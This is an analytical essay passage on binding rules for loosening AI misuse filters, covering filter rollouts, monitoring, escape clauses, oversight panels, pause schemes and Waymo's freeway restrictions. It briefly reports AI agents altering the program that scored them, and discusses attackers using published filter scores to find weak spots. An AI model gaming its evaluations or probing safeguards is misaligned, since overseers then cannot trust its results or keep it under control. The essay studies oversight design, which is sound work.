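Parents in the rotavirus trial consented, and researchers phoned or visited them after every dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A chatbot company doesn't know what its users do with the answers they get, and the people most at risk from a looser biology filter may not use the chatbot. The company can announce the rollout publicly, but it can't ask potential victims for consent.

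Poor follow-up can also bias the alarm. The coin toss is fair only if reviewers are equally likely to find a miss by either filter. Suppose their monitoring software finds half of the old filter's misses but only a sixth of the new one's, because it was trained on the same data as the new filter. The new filter could then let through three times as many harmful requests as the old one while the number of confirmed misses was the same for both. The company can reduce this risk by having people, or a slower and more capable model, read the requests that the new filter allowed and the old one would have blocked. There would be about 1,500 of these a day at the 1% stage.

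Users cannot protect themselves by leaving the trial, so the company must be able to end it quickly. The old filter should return as soon as the alarm sounds, without an executive's approval, and the new one should come back only if the panel agrees. The company also has to practise the switch, because a fallback that takes a week to restore gives little protection. Automatic reversal can keep 25 harmful answers from becoming 2,500, but as Lonkar notes, going back to an earlier version cannot undo what has already happened in the outside world.

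## The arguments for and against binding commitments

The invented company's rule limits what its own executives can decide. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a commitment this strict for a misuse filter. They may want to avoid the inconvenience, but there are also respectable reasons to keep such decisions open.

### Promises that become tempting to break

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that makes the best available choice at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood protection. But people build there anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be better than letting them flood.

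Suppose the houses are worth 30 to their owners, a flood would do 100 of damage, and a dam would cost taxpayers 60.

| What happens | Owners | Taxpayers | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People build, and the government keeps its word | −70 | 0 | −70 |
| People build, and the government pays for a dam | +30 | −60 | −30 |

Once the houses exist, the total is −30 with the dam and −70 without it, so the government builds the dam. If a law had made the dam impossible, nobody would have built the houses and the total would have been 0. Promising not to build the dam was a good policy, but once the houses existed, keeping the promise was worse than breaking it, even though the government had learned nothing new and its goals had not changed. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

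An AI company that promises strict filters gets much of the benefit at launch, when the promise reassures regulators and the public. Afterwards it keeps that benefit but continues to lose customers because of the filters, so it has a reason to loosen them. Users who know that the company loosens filters when enough people complain have a reason to complain loudly, much as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect them from floods. The company therefore comes under more pressure than it would if everyone knew that complaints could not affect its decision.

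The comparison is imperfect because a company also learns a lot after launch, and changing its mind based on new evidence is not time inconsistency. But the two look the same to outsiders unless the company wrote down beforehand what evidence would change its mind.

Most of the pressure on companies is also to loosen restrictions, because people report wrongful blocks but not harmful requests that get through. Suppose a company reviews its filter every quarter and responds to complaints each time with a small change that lets through 20% more harmful requests. After four reviews, twice as many get through, though nobody decided on an increase that large.

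Outsiders can also check whether a company has followed a written rule. A journalist or an auditor can find out whether a filter caught 95% of the requests in a test, but not whether executives were right to feel ready to loosen a restriction. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of standards set in advance. Clinical trials use them because otherwise "the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed", and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in calmer times.

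### What rules get wrong

Some researchers doubt that anyone can write good rules for a technology as unpredictable as AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to financial markets and power grids, where a small fault can spread into a large failure that nobody predicted. They consider detailed rules that try to cover every contingency "inherently limited". The European Union, for example, can change the list of high-risk uses in its AI Act, but it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. The three researchers do not think this lack of clarity is necessarily a defect.

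They also want regulators to act early on incomplete information, as governments must when they decide on lockdowns at the start of a pandemic. That is a good argument for using judgment about when to tighten restrictions. It is weaker for loosening them, because waiting for evidence usually just prolongs an inconvenience, although a filter that blocks doctors during an outbreak could lead to deaths.

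People may also game a published threshold. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal for AI developers to stop work together when a model proves dangerous, Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer might run its tests in a way that keeps its models below the danger threshold, perhaps without meaning to. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A filter team could similarly drop the hardest requests from its test as unrealistic. AI systems can cheat too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own evaluations in 2026, AI agents altered the program that was scoring them.

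Attackers can also use published results. If a company reports that its filter catches 99% of requests about one subject and 90% about another, attackers learn which subject to try first. Anthropic gave a related reason for hiding its restriction on AI research, which was that users can probe a safeguard they know about. A panel like the invented company's reduces this danger if it keeps both the test requests and the detailed scores secret. Outsiders then have to trust the panel, but without a published rule they would have to trust the company.

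A rule can also keep a useless restriction in place. Suppose a company requires any new filter to catch 99.5% of the harmful requests in its test, but the experts who wrote the test mislabelled 1% of them, which are harmless. A perfect filter would let those through, score 99% and fail every time. A manager would soon spot the mistake, but a strict rule exists to prevent her from changing the test after seeing the result. Anthropic had a similar worry in 2024, when it stopped naming its danger tests in advance.

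### Rivals who make no promises

Companies also say binding themselves alone would put them at too great a disadvantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this argument. A company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place among the leaders, "while the world is no safer". Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause.

How much competition matters here depends on what a company gives up by making the promise. A long pause in training might lose it its lead. A company that keeps a biology filter until the replacement passes a test loses some biologists' subscriptions, and it loses less than that by announcing the pass mark. Anthropic kept almost all of biology blocked on Fable 5 for two months after launch while rivals sold their own models, so competition evidently leaves room for some restraint. Competition is a poor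 reason not to write down a threshold, though it is a good reason to choose one the company can keep to.

Rosenbacke and colleagues divide commitments in a similar way. They want each company to publish its rules, and the names of the people who can override them, without waiting for other companies. Binding stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, just as some treaties bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them. They also think openness could win customers, because a hospital or bank needs to be able to defend its choice of supplier, but they admit this works only if buyers ask about it.

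### Giving the decision to someone else

A company can change a rule it wrote itself, so some proposals would take the decision away from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent team inside each leading AI company, with the power to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The companies would pay into a shared fund so that none of them directly paid its own supervisors. Whoever could stop a release would not report to the chief executive. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI do not have the power to stop a release.

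Alaga and Schuett focus on how work resumes after a pause. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and they all resume only after reaching a safety threshold. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on who decides when the pause ends, and the scheme has four versions.

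| Version | Who decides that work may resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer | Only public pressure holds it to the pause |
| Contract between developers | The developers together | One of them can pay the penalty and carry on, and the contract may break competition law |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Lawmakers have to pass it |

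Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising because it would do more good than a voluntary pause and is more realistic than a new law. They also suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the threshold for pausing. The same idea could apply to a filter. Suppose a company switches a filter off when it catches less than 95% of 1,000 test requests, and back on when it catches 95% or more. A filter whose true rate is exactly 95% would fail almost half its tests by chance, so the company would keep switching it on and off. If the company switched the filter off only below 93%, the filter would fail by chance less than 1% of the time.

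Outside control still requires judgment. Alaga and Schuett expect that whoever ends a pause will need discretion, and Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules only "relocate" discretion to the people who define and measure the trigger. An outside supervisor may also be biased toward keeping restrictions for too long, because the public will blame her for a disastrous miss but few people will thank her for unblocking a million harmless questions.

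A regulator can also wait too long to act. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them. Recording refusals to loosen a restriction in the same way would make excessive caution easier to see.

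The evidence for the proposal is limited. It lists fifty older institutions in which someone could say no, from the jury to the football referee, but offers them as illustrations and does not claim they prove the design would work for AI. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. An outside body with power but no published rule also creates problems, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when the US government restricted Fable 5 "until further notice".

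### A rule that can be broken at a price

Economists who accepted Kydland and Prescott's argument soon saw that a central bank that always follows a simple rule cannot respond to a war or a banking crisis. In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed what economists call an escape clause, under which the bank follows the rule in normal times but departs from it after a large shock and incurs a penalty for doing so.

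A company should lose enough by overriding its rule that it won't give in to ordinary complaints, but not so much that it won't fix a serious mistake. Suppose it would gain 2 from giving in to complaints and 50 from fixing a badly mistaken threshold. If it loses 1 by overriding the rule, it will do so whenever people complain, and it may as well have no rule. If it loses 100, it will leave the mistaken threshold in place. Any loss between 2 and 50 would deter the first kind of override and still allow the second.

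*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Susanne Lohmann, 1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule her if it accepts a penalty. The government does best when that penalty is above zero but finite. The banker then sets policy as she thinks best in normal times, but in a crisis she adjusts it just enough to avoid being overruled. The power to overrule her therefore affects policy even though the government doesn't use it. Similarly, an AI company's panel might correct a faulty test before executives had to ask for an override.

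In these models, the government uses a central bank's escape clause when overriding the rule is good for the country, but an AI company gains from new subscribers whether or not a looser filter hurts anyone else. If the only penalties for an override were fines and embarrassment, the company would use it for the changes that earned it the most, and a product launch worth billions of dollars could outweigh almost any fine. Someone outside the company therefore also has to judge the reason for the override.

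British law combines several of these safeguards. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give the central bank orders on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. The Treasury appears never to have used the power. By contrast, the bank's governor has written many public letters explaining why inflation was more than a percentage point from its target, which suggests that publishing a reason is a weak deterrent by itself.

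The hypothetical chatbot company could adopt a similar clause. Executives could loosen the filter without a passing test result if they published the reason under their own names, the outside panel signed it, and the change expired after 14 days. The panel could renew the change once. To keep it after that, the company would have to run the test or propose a new rule. Tightening the filter would need no signature, because waiting for one could be dangerous.

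Suppose a rare disease breaks out and the filter blocks doctors who ask how it spreads. Writing and checking 5,000 new test requests would take far too long. The company could ask the panel to unblock questions about that disease for verified clinicians, and the panel would probably agree within hours. If a rival instead released a less restricted model and customers started leaving, the company could also ask for an override, but it would have to publish that reason, and the panel would have little reason to approve it.

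The history of the gold standard suggests that a company's override should also depend on something outsiders can confirm, and that the old filter should return by default. Bordo and Kydland's *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995) describes how countries could stop exchanging banknotes for gold during a war, as long as people expected them to return to the old rate afterwards. Britain stopped in 1797, during its wars with France, and returned to the old rate in 1821. The exception was believable partly because everybody could see the war and the government could not easily invent one.

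Maurice Obstfeld found in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1997) that an escape clause can help cause the crisis it was meant for. If traders expect a country to use the clause and abandon its fixed exchange rate, they demand higher interest rates, which make the fixed rate more expensive to defend and may force the country to abandon it. Similarly, if an AI company listed "widespread user dissatisfaction" as a ground for an override, users who wanted a looser filter would know that organising mass complaints could help trigger one.

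### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

California's restriction on Waymo, a driverless taxi company, is a useful test of what a preset rule should measure. Waymo's overall safety record is good. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

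But on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already restricted its own freeway driving twice that year. The first two rows of the table come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency.

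| Month | What happened | Who restricted freeway driving | Condition for lifting the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo | Improvements in how the cars notice and respond to closures |
| May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo | Finding the causes and dealing with them |
| November | Three cars entered a closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic | California, then Waymo in its other markets | Evidence that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards |

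Both of Waymo's own conditions were about completing repairs. The company began updating its software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, and the recall report doesn't specify a test result that the new software had to achieve first. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo cited the updates when it announced in late July that riders could use freeways again. The repairs may well have helped, but installing them did not prove that they worked. *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the DMV noted the November closure incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

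A rule based on Waymo's overall injury rate would not have revealed the problem. Suppose 1 in every 10,000 miles runs through a freeway construction zone, and the cars crash 100 times as often there as elsewhere. Their overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%, and an 82% advantage over human drivers would still round to 82%. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so counting crashes inside construction zones would not have revealed the problem either.

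The rule would have needed to count entries into closed lanes, whether or not anyone was hurt, and compare them with the number of closures the cars encountered. It should also count distinct closures rather than the cars that pass them. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, and 1,000 successful trips past one well-marked closure would be little evidence of how the cars would handle the next one.

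Even with the right measure, gathering enough evidence would take a long time. If the fleet met 100 different closures a night and wrongly entered 1 in 1,000, it would drive into a construction zone about every ten nights, which is far too often. Reducing that to one entry every 200 nights would require an error rate of 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 60,000 closures without a mistake to show this, or 600 nights of driving. It would therefore have to rely partly on staged closures on a test track, and on freeway driving with trained specialists behind the wheel, which it has continued during the pause. It could also protect workers by planning routes around known closures, so that the cars met fewer of them.

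California's general rules for driverless cars require a test distance that proves little on its own. Manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for ordinary-sized vehicles, among other requirements (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At the rate in the independent study, human drivers would have only about 0.2 crashes over that distance. If a car met one construction zone every 1,000 miles, it would meet 50 of them, and even if it entered no closed lanes in the test, its true rate of entering them could still be about 6%.

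The rule's wording would matter as much as its numbers. A rule written in June would probably have covered construction zones, because those had caused the recall, but it might not have covered the car that tried to pass the police on Interstate 280 on 6 November. A broader rule could cover both by counting every failure to obey a sign, cone or officer closing a lane or holding back traffic. Some future failure will fall outside that wording too, perhaps on a flooded road, and the DMV needs the discretion to restrict the cars when that happens, as Kolt and colleagues would expect.

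The DMV's stated reasons for the restriction leave out that some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now go with a human driver. If the cars are as much safer than humans on freeways as they are overall, the restriction could cause more crashes than it prevents. The overall figures do not show whether it would, because Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas and most of its miles were probably on ordinary streets. Road workers also bear a risk they did not choose, unlike passengers, who can decide whether to get in. A good rule would therefore need a separate crash rate for freeways as well as the number of closed lanes the cars enter.

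Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV will review whatever corrective steps Waymo submits and has given no timeline. The DMV's reported condition for reopening the freeways covers the right situations but includes no error rate or number of tests. The department could still set both before Waymo submits its evidence. Otherwise it will have to decide how much evidence is enough after seeing the results, while Waymo and its riders wait.
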